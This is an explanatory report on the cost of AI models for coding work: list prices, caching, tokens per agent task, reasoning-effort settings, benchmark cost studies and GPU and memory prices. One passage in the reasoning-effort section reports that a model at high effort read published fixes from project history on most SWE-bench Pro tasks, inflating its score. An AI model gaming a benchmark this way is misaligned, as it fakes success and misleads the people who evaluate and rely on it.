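The list price of OpenAI's flagship models has fallen unevenly. Weighting three parts input to one part output, as Epoch AI does, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo $15 that November, and GPT-4o $7.50 in May 2024. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, TestingCatalog reported prices of $1.75 for input and $14 for output, a weighted average of $4.81. The average then rose to $20 in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $16. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the price fell 2.3-fold in more than three and a half years.

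Part of the rise depends on which model counts as the flagship. GPT-5.2 also came in a Pro version that cost $21 and $168, more than Astra does. GPT-6.2 Sol, the next model down from Astra, costs $2 and $10, which is close to the ordinary GPT-5.2. OpenAI has added a more expensive class of model above the old one, and so has Anthropic. Anthropic's Opus models cost $15 and $75 as recently as Opus 4.1, and Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20, but Claude Fable now sits above Opus. The latest Fable costs $8 and $40, "down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

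The price can also rise between versions of a product that keeps the same name, such as Google's Gemini Flash. In May 2026 Google charged $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $0.50 and $3 with Gemini 3 Flash. The standard price of Gemini 3.8 Flash is $1.50 and $7.50, although Google charges half that until the end of 2026.

The table gives standard prices per million tokens in early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The last column instead gives the cost of the example request described earlier, from late in a coding session, in which the model reuses 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. That cost includes the small extra amount Anthropic and OpenAI charge to store new tokens in the cache.

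| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One agent request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 7.9 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 6.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 3.1 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | 1.4 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | n/a |
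| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 12.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 3.1 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | 1.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.3 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 6.1 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | 4.6 cents |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | 2.3 cents |

OpenAI's page lists prices for Terra and Luna only at a half-price rate for slower service, so the table doubles those figures. The doubled Luna price matches the standard price in Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

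For a coding agent, the price of cached input can matter more than the headline input and output prices. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, but the example request costs 60% more with Astra because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached tokens. Opus 5.5's headline prices are half of Fable's, but the request costs only 20% less because the cached price is the same. Without caching, the request would cost $1.91 with Fable, 24 times as much as with caching.

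Cached prices have also fallen faster than headline prices. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut input and output prices by 20% and the cached price by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. Epoch AI's and Du's measures would both miss most of that saving.

Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 and later models use a new tokenizer, which may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. The input price per token fell 3.75-fold from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, but the price of sending the same file may have fallen by as little as 2.8-fold. All three providers charge for reasoning as output, so a model that reasons at length costs more per answer at the same list price.

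Customers can get a discount for waiting or pay extra for speed. Anthropic takes 50% off work that it can process in batches when convenient. OpenAI takes 40% off background requests if it has eight hours to finish them. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times from March 2027. These surcharges fit the trade-off between speed and batch size.

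Hosted open-weight models usually cost less than closed ones. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a weekly price index covering 1,752 products from 44 vendors, puts the difference at 81%. Among the cheapest is Gemma 3 4B, an older Google model small enough for a laptop, which the price comparison site LM Market Cap lists at $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output. But the cheapest closed models are now priced in a similar range. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that GPT-5.6 Luna, since replaced by GPT-6 Luna, was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. A programmer who chooses a hosted open model to save money should therefore compare it with Luna or Haiku as well as with the flagships.

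### The average price that customers pay

Ramp, a corporate spending company, calculates the effective price per million tokens for American businesses. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. At that pace it would fall almost 3-fold in a year, though measuring from a peak makes any decline look steeper.

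Some of the fall came from price cuts. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic had also announced cuts. Some came from customers switching models. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian said companies were moving to mid-tier models such as Terra and Sonnet.

A switch like that lowers the average price per token even if no model's price changes. Suppose frontier tokens cost $1.00 per million and all others cost $0.20. If the frontier share of tokens falls from 53% to 45%, the average falls from $0.62 to $0.56 per million, or 10%.

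Longer agent conversations probably also lower the average price per token, because they raise the share of cached tokens, even though each request costs more. An effective price of $0.68 is far below the input price of any mid-tier or frontier model in the table, so most of the tokens must be cached input or come from very cheap models. The example request, whose tokens are nearly all cached, costs about $0.33 per million tokens with Fable 5.2.

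Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price on Ramp's measure fell 38% to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22% to $0.90. Kharazian took the gap as a sign that Anthropic probably still had some power to set prices, but less than before. Ramp's figures cover the companies that use its platform, and only 3.6% of those companies use open-source or Chinese models, so they are weak evidence about programmers who rely on those models.

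Roytburg also mentions that the LLM Expenditure Index, from the data firm Silicon Data, had started to fall by June. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the drop to a split between frontier AI, which only a few technology-heavy companies can afford, and the "everyday" AI that other businesses use. That explanation makes sense only if the index gives more weight to models that are used more, so the index presumably has the same ambiguity as Ramp's. Neither index can show whether a given programmer is paying less for a given task.

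### Whether growing use cancels out falling prices

A lower price per token saves nothing if each task needs proportionally more tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that much of the recent progress in AI has come from letting models use more tokens on each problem. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, these extra tokens cost money every time someone uses the model, so on his view the best results could remain expensive. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the high cost is temporary because later models reach the same result for much less.

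gu-log describes an example on Denain's side. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens on a set of university-level maths problems and got about 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score on a low reasoning setting with 5 million tokens. That is almost 90% fewer tokens in eight months. The saving in dollars was smaller, since o4-mini was a small model with a lower price per token than GPT-5.2.

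The disagreement is largely about which task to follow over time. If the number of tokens per task grows by a factor g each year and the price per token falls by a factor f, the cost per task is multiplied by g ÷ f. Suppose someone always uses the newest flagship, and their tokens per task grow 3-fold a year, an invented but moderate rate. Du's estimate puts f at about 1.2 for this user, so the cost per task rises about 2.5-fold a year. For someone whose tasks are the same kind as last year's and need no more tokens, g is 1, and even a 5-fold annual fall in price cuts the cost per task by 80% a year.

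Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell steeply, but that top scores depended on costlier models, which fits both positions. For programmers, then, Denain's argument applies best to routine work and Ord's to the hardest work that the newest models can do. A team that keeps sending routine work to the latest flagship model pays the flagship's price and misses the savings.

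### Whether prices cover the cost to serve

Providers don't publish what their closed models cost to run, but open models allow a rough comparison. SemiAnalysis put the hardware cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to coding agents at about $0.037 per million tokens, at 70 tokens per second for each user. Anthropic's charge for the example request, about $0.33 per million, is about nine times that. Anthropic would lose money on the hardware only if Fable cost more than about nine times as much to serve as V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 151 tokens per second, the estimated cost of serving V4 Pro rises to $0.121 per million, and Anthropic's charge is less than three times that.

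That estimate assumes busy servers and the hardware costs of a very large company. It leaves out staff, idle capacity, free users and research for the next model. Metered prices for frontier models therefore probably cover hardware costs comfortably, but they may not cover everything the company spends.

Price cuts also give some idea of the margins. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, either the old price had been at least five times the cost of serving the model, or that cost had fallen steeply since launch, or the new price was below cost. A steep fall is possible, since SemiAnalysis saw better software halve the cost of serving one open model in less than two months, but a fivefold fall from software alone would be unusual.

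Du argues that high prices for reasoning models reflect market power, because DeepSeek could not have sold R1 profitably at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But R1 and o1 are different models, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when GPT-4o and the cheap DeepSeek-V2 came out, and attributes this to competition. The venture capital firm a16z had earlier argued similarly that because any company can host open models, rival hosts push each other's margins down.

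It is hard to say how much of the total fall in prices came from thinner margins. Epoch AI considered whether they contributed and found no clear evidence that they did. Du's paper attributes essentially all of the cost reduction to software and model design and none to graphics processors. However, the software and design figure is whatever remains after subtracting the factors Du measured, so it could include lower margins. Companies can raise margins again, so price cuts that came from thinner margins are less secure for customers than those that came from more efficient models.

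Some prices are announced as temporary. Google gave back half of what customers spent on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon until 30 November 2026, and the effective price doubled the next day from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in November. The introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash ends on 31 December. A team choosing a model at a promotional price should calculate its cost at the standard price.

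Gartner forecasts that providers' costs for running a trillion-parameter model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, an average of at least 1.6-fold a year. This is much slower than Epoch AI's rates, partly because Gartner holds the size of the model constant. If a model with 30 billion parameters matches an older one with a trillion, the price of that capability falls sharply, but the cost of running a trillion parameters doesn't change. Gartner also modelled a mixture of older and newer chips, and found considerably higher costs than with the latest chips alone.

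Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass all of these savings on to customers. It also says agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If prices did fall 10-fold, a company that replaced a chatbot with an agent would pay between half as much and three times as much per task. If providers kept half of the savings, prices would fall by only 45%, and the agent would cost between 2.75 and 16.5 times as much per task as the chatbot did.

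## What a finished coding task costs

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug pays for a whole session of tokens, and sometimes for a session that fixes nothing. The cost per task is the price of all the tokens in one attempt, whether or not the attempt works. The cost per solved task is total spending on attempts divided by the number of tasks the model completes correctly. If an attempt costs c on average and a share p of attempts succeed, then:

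cost per solved task = c ÷ p

A lower token price may not reduce the cost per attempt or the cost per solved task. Suppose one model charges half as much per token as another but uses 1.5 times as many tokens, so each attempt costs 25% less. If it solves 50% of tasks and the other solves 80%, its cost per solved task is 20% higher.

Failed tasks reduce the savings from cheaper models by widely varying amounts. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactoring jobs, Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.49 per task, 59% less than GPT-5.2 at $3.60. But Gemini solved only 19.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 41.2%, so Gemini's cost per solved task was $7.68, only 12% less than GPT-5.2's $8.74. The open model GLM-5 cost $0.24 per task and solved 36.5%, so its cost per solved task was $0.66, 92% less than GPT-5.2's.

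The average cost per solved task also understates the cost of solving additional tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four agent configurations on 300 tasks. The cheapest configuration cost $0.10 per attempt and solved 65.67% of the tasks, while the most accurate cost $0.52 and solved 76.67%. The average cost per solved task was $0.16 for the cheapest and $0.68 for the most accurate. Running the most accurate configuration on all 300 tasks would cost about $125 more than running the cheapest and solve 33 more tasks, or about $3.80 per additional task solved.

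A model that solves only easy tasks can have a very low cost per solved task, so *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, counts a saving only if the cheaper system solves as many tasks as the best single model. Neither measure includes the time a person spends checking the code. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) treats that time as a separate part of a project's cost.

### How input grows with each round

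A short formula gives the total input when an agent resends the whole conversation in every round. Let S be the number of tokens in the first prompt, and d the number each round adds, counting both the model's output and the results of its tool calls. In round k the agent sends S + (k − 1)d tokens. Over n rounds the total is:

total input = nS + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

With a first prompt of 20,000 tokens, 3,000 new tokens per round and 50 rounds, the first term is 1 million tokens and the second is 3.675 million, for a total of about 4.7 million. The final prompt is 167,000 tokens long, so the model has received each of those tokens 28 times on average.

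By the same formula, shortening the first prompt by 20% reduces total input by only 4%. Reducing what each round adds by 20% saves 16%, and finishing in 40 rounds instead of 50 saves 33%. Splitting the work into two sessions of 25 rounds saves 40%, if the second session can start from a 20,000-token prompt without gathering the same information again.

### Prompt caching

Providers reduce the cost of all this repetition by keeping the keys and values that the model computes during prefill. In the example session, caching works like this:

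1. The agent sends its first prompt of 20,000 tokens. The model processes it, and the provider stores the resulting keys and values and charges the "cache write" price, which is slightly higher than the ordinary input price.
2. The agent sends the second prompt, which consists of the same 20,000 tokens followed by 3,000 new ones. The provider looks for the longest stored text that matches the beginning of the prompt.
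3. The server loads the stored keys and values for the matching part, and the provider charges the much lower "cache read" price for those tokens.
4. The model processes only the 3,000 new tokens. The provider adds them to the cache at the write price, so that the next round can reuse 23,000 tokens.

The match must be exact from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. An agent that put the current time at the top of its instructions would lose the benefit of the cache in every round.

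In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens, $6.25 per million cache-write tokens and $0.50 per million cache-read tokens. The session costs in the table are based on these rates.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 4,675,000 | $5.00 | $23.38 |
| With caching: writes | 167,000 | $6.25 | $1.04 |
| With caching: reads | 4,508,000 | $0.50 | $2.25 |
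| With caching: total | 4,675,000 | | $3.30 |

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8's July price as $25 per million output tokens. If the model generates 500 of the 3,000 tokens that each round adds, output adds $0.63 to the task's cost.

At Opus 5.5's December prices, the input for the same session would cost $1.74, or 47% less, mostly because cache reads are 60% cheaper.

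Caching lowers the price of the repeated input but doesn't change how it grows. A 100-round session would cost $10.25 at the mid-2026 rates, about three times as much as a 50-round session. The cache also expires, and Anthropic's basic write price covers five minutes of storage. If the programmer takes a long break after round 50, the next prompt costs $1.06 instead of about 10 cents because the provider has to process and store all 170,000 tokens again.

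El-Ramly cites tests by Lumer and colleagues in which caching cut the cost of agent work by 41 to 80% across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some companies that host open models don't offer caching, which can cancel out a small model's cost advantage. Qwen3-Coder-Next has about 3 billion active parameters, but its cost per problem on the SWE-rebench coding leaderboard came close to that of the far larger GLM-5 once the leaderboard's operators priced cached tokens as ordinary input. GLM-5 also used the fewest tokens per problem of the leading open models.

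### Where the money goes in an agent's session

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed study of agents' token use. It ran eight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times per task, for a total of 16,000 runs, all with the same agent program, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. All are now at least a generation old, so the patterns are more useful than the exact amounts.

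An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference.

Bai and colleagues also divided each Sonnet 4.5 session into five phases: setting up, exploring the code, fixing it, testing the fix and finishing. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, even though they are the cheapest kind of token. In one session that the paper follows round by round, the cost of cache reads rose slowly and steadily. Rounds were expensive when the agent added something new to the conversation by opening a file, running tests or writing a script.

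The cost of a task is hard to predict. Averaged over models and runs, the most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. When the same model attempted the same task four times, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Human estimates of difficulty help only a little. Of the tasks that engineers expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take more than an hour.

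Spending more on a task didn't reliably improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. This suggests that a long session is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a lower spending limit would be harmless, since a run may become expensive because it is already going badly.

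Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average. The ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that none did, so it doesn't just reflect some models working longer on harder problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the tasks no model solved than on those every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

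Bai and colleagues also asked each model to inspect the code and forecast its own token use before starting the task. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. The forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

The choice of agent program also affects cost, as the different token counts for Kimi K3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 showed. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks in Claude Code as in the open agent OpenCode, but in Claude Code it cost more than the benchmark's average of $1.59 per task, and in OpenCode it cost less.

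### When the cheaper model costs more

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what the models cost to run on nine datasets. They compared every pair of models on each dataset, and in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash is the main example of a model that had lower token prices but cost more to run. Its combined input and output price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but running all nine datasets cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's output price was 4.7 times Gemini's, but Gemini used 6.1 times as many reasoning tokens. On one competition maths problem, which both models got right, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749.

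The reversal was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of 962 competitive programming problems. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Input plus output price, per million | Cost of all 962 problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $162.59 | 16.9 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $106.53 | 11.1 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $51.17 | 5.3 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $77.21 | 8.0 cents |

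To check what caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per dataset fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs.

The study is an imperfect guide to choosing a model because it doesn't measure spending per correct answer and didn't use prompt caching. Settings also differed between models. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower list price, but Haiku's extended reasoning was off. List prices gave the right order in nearly four-fifths of the comparisons, so PitchBook overstates the point when it says that the token price "says almost nothing about what a task costs".

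Agents seem to make reversals more common. In a May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues expanded the test to 12 kinds of task, including agent work, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. They found that reversals also happen because one model may need ten times as many rounds as another for the same request. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make large codebases run faster, found that weaker models often used more tokens. The higher-priced models ranked best even after the benchmark accounted for cost.

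The same effect can offset a model's higher token price. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But in Artificial Analysis results that Willison (2026) quoted that month, the two models cost about the same per coding task at their highest settings, and Astra scored two points higher. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5.1 on coding at about 60% of the cost per task. Astra and Fable had the same headline prices, and Fable had the larger discount on cached tokens, so Astra's lower cost came from using fewer tokens.

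Cheap models can still beat more expensive ones. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to find bugs in existing code and compared their findings with bugs that maintainers had fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, found more of these bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol on a medium setting, with fewer false alarms and at less than a fifth of the cost. Even the best model found less than 21% of the bugs.

### Reasoning effort

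Most providers now let users choose how much a model reasons, typically on a scale from "none" or "low" to "max". This setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of their settings. To separate wasted effort from useful effort, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the extra effort was unnecessary.

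On such tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.27 on low effort and $1.24 on "xhigh". Reasoning tokens account for only part of the increase. The average session also grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Across all models and benchmarks, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that didn't need it.

Turning reasoning off does not always save money. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning. Without reasoning, the model planned less and so needed more rounds, each of which sent the conversation again.

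Models usually solve more tasks at higher effort, but not always. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per setting, so some of this is chance. On SWE-bench Pro, part of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from cheating. Sol read the published fix in the project's history on 75% of tasks at "xhigh", compared with 15.9% at low effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

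Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a failed check solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. It also cost less for most of the closed models. This approach needs a check that can recognise failure, which their benchmarks provided but everyday work often doesn't.

### How the task description changes the bill

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured how the description of a coding task affects the cost of running an AI agent on it. He took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote 12 descriptions of each, including a full specification with eight sections, a short account of what the user needs, the raw output of a failing test, and the solution itself. Kimi K3 worked from each description 15 times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

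Cutting the full specification down to the short account raised the average cost by 29.7% and the number of rounds by 16.4%. The cost rose on all five tasks, by between 13% and 115%. With so few tasks, the average is uncertain, and Smékal's 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%.

Removing most individual sections, such as the general success criteria, the list of edge cases or the functional requirements, made no measurable difference to the cost. Removing the concrete test scenarios, such as "given this dataset, when the user does this, then the result should be that", added 7% to the number of rounds. On low effort, the raw output of the failing test was the cheapest realistic description for four of the five tasks. Both results suggest that specifying exactly which cases must work helps the model more than polished prose does.

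The effort setting affected cost more than the wording of the description did. A typical run cost $0.12 on low effort and $0.56 on the maximum. The description also mattered less at higher settings, perhaps because the model reasoned at length regardless of the description. None of the changes clearly affected the success rate, but Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

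Smékal's breakdown of spending differs from that of Bai and colleagues. In his runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The two results are compatible because output's share of the cost depends on prices, the length of the session and how much the model reasons. In the 50-round example with Opus, output makes up 16% of the cost if the model generates 500 tokens per round and 36% if it generates 1,500. Using fewer rounds saves on both input and output, whereas trimming the prompt saves only on input.

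A trial run gave a much better forecast of the cost than the model's own guess. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the pattern of the other four tasks, the typical error was 161%. After one low-effort run of the new task, which cost 11 cents on average, the typical error for other settings and descriptions fell to 36%. Ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%. No description made the cost more predictable from one run to the next, so a team would still need to budget about 1.9 times the prediction to cover 90% of the settings.

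### What current models cost per task

Benchmark operators now often publish costs alongside scores. In the table, the cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The results are from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Ruby on Rails (2026) and *SWE Atlas* (2026). In the Ruby on Rails benchmark, agents make small changes to a web application. In *SWE Atlas*, they answer questions about code and write tests.

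| Source | Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Claude Opus 5 | 97% | $1.29 | $1.33 |
| Ruby on Rails | GLM-5.3-Flash | 83% | $0.05 | $0.06 |
| Ruby on Rails | Grok 4.6 | 83% | about $0.79 | about $0.95 |
| SWE Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | about 15% | about $0.35 | about $2.30 |
| SWE Atlas | GPT-5.3 Codex | about 35% | about $1.15 | about $3.30 |
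| SWE Atlas | GPT-5.4 | about 40% | about $1.90 | about $4.75 |

Costs from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the tasks differ so much in length and difficulty. In the Rails test, GLM-5.3-Flash and Grok 4.6 solved the same share of tasks, but Grok cost 15 times as much. *Delegent* (2026) reports that a frontier model working alone cost $2.11 per task on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, even though nearly all of its input came from the cache.

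Some of the newest figures come from *Frontier3DBench* (November 2026), which gives coding agents 145 tasks building 3D objects, scenes and small worlds. This work is specialised, and the score is a quality rating rather than a success rate.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 48.56 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 57.45 | at least $0.45 |
| Sol | 66.02 | $1.01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55.96 | $1.54 |
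| Astra | 63.85 | $5.58 |
| Opus | 62.29 | $21.17 |

Sol had the best score and cost less than a fifth as much as Astra. Opus has a lower token price than Astra but cost almost four times as much per task. The costs cover only the final attempt at each task, the one that produced output, so a user who also had to pay for failed attempts would spend more.

Artificial Analysis tries to make its figures closer to what a regular customer would pay. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes three attempts at each of 322 tasks. Artificial Analysis calculates costs from the token counts, each provider's current prices (including charges for cache writes), and ongoing measurements of how often the provider's cache works. The cost per task is an average over all attempts, successful or not, so a reader still has to divide it by the success rate to get the cost of a finished task. The figures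 also assume payment by the token, but the *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page notes that many people use these agents through a subscription. For them, an expensive task uses more of the monthly limit without adding to the bill.

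## Prices of graphics processors and memory

The cost of a token depends on the hourly cost of the hardware, which rose for most buyers in 2026 because memory chips became scarce. Gaming cards, Macs and data-centre GPUs use different kinds of memory, but the same few companies make nearly all of it, and they now supply AI data centres first.

### Four prices for the same hardware

A processor's price per unit of performance is its purchase price divided by the number of calculations it can do per second. The rental price is what a data centre charges for an hour's use. Depreciation is the value the hardware loses while someone owns it.

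Graphics processors can become more expensive while the price of each unit of performance falls. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, so the price of each unit of performance fell about 37-fold. Across AI chips, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling roughly every 21 months.

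That trend measures only arithmetic speed, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which divides a chip's theoretical peak speed by its purchase price. When a model generates text for one user, its speed depends mostly on memory, so the improvement for someone running a model at home is smaller than 49% a year.

Rents can rise even for an ageing chip. In calculations from 2025, Erdil assumed that an H100 rented for $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 by mid-October 2026. Nvidia had released several faster chips by then.

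Depreciation depends on what the hardware is worth at the end:

depreciation per hour = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ hours owned

A $4,000 card depreciates by $0.15 an hour if it is worthless after three years, as in the earlier example, but by only $0.08 if the owner can sell it for $2,000. If a shortage raises the purchase price to $5,000 and the resale value to $3,500, the card costs 25% more to buy, but its depreciation falls to $0.06 an hour. If the shortage ends before the owner sells the card, and the resale value drops to $1,000, depreciation rises to $0.15 an hour again.

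### Three kinds of memory

For a local user, memory size usually matters more than processor speed. Even a fast 16 GB card can't hold both Qwen3.8-27B and a long conversation.

Data-centre GPUs, gaming cards and unified-memory computers use different forms of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), used mainly in data-centre GPUs, consists of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor. Gaming cards use graphics memory (GDDR) in separate chips around the GPU. Unified-memory computers, such as Macs, have a single pool of low-power DRAM (LPDDR) that the main processor and the graphics processor share. LPDDR is slower than HBM and GDDR, but a desktop machine that uses it can have far more memory than a gaming card.

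The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for the speed limit with one user.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ceiling for a dense 27-billion model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.3 terabytes per second | 244 tokens per second |
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 terabytes per second | 133 tokens per second |
| LPDDR | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 0.26 terabytes per second | 19 tokens per second |

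The AMD machine would be very slow running a dense model as an agent, but it does better with a sparse one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes up 56 GB of memory, too much for any gaming card, but it has only 6 billion active parameters, so the AMD machine could run it at up to about 85 tokens per second.

### How AI demand raises the price of all of them

Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They make server, graphics and laptop memory from the same basic memory cells and can move much of their capacity from one type to another, but a silicon wafer used for one type can't be used for the others. Adding capacity is slow because a new factory needs a cleanroom. In *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce expected makers to increase output in 2026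 mainly by moving to denser manufacturing processes.

Memory prices rose in 2026 mainly because of demand for ordinary server memory, not high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce reports that contract prices for HBM fell that year. Cloud companies were buying far more memory for general-purpose servers, partly because coding agents and similar systems run their tools on them. These companies accepted steep price increases, and makers of PCs and phones had to do the same to get any supply.

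A small shortage can raise memory prices sharply. In *Forecast*, a summary of research for Gartner, Pant (2026) expected DRAM prices to rise 125% in 2026 because supply would fall 6.3% short of demand. Pant also expected the shortage to eliminate 7% of the demand from phones and PCs, measured in gigabytes.

Graphics memory rose in price even when demand for it was disappointing, which is good evidence that memory prices are rising because different types share production capacity. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card had not generated the expected orders for GDDR7, the newest type of graphics memory, and that weak laptop sales had also reduced demand. Prices still rose because makers were moving capacity to other products. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026), an article for Taiwan's Newtalk,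 reports that by October some PC brands were considering the older GDDR6 to save money. But makers were phasing out GDDR6, and server memory was taking the advanced production lines that GDDR7 needs.

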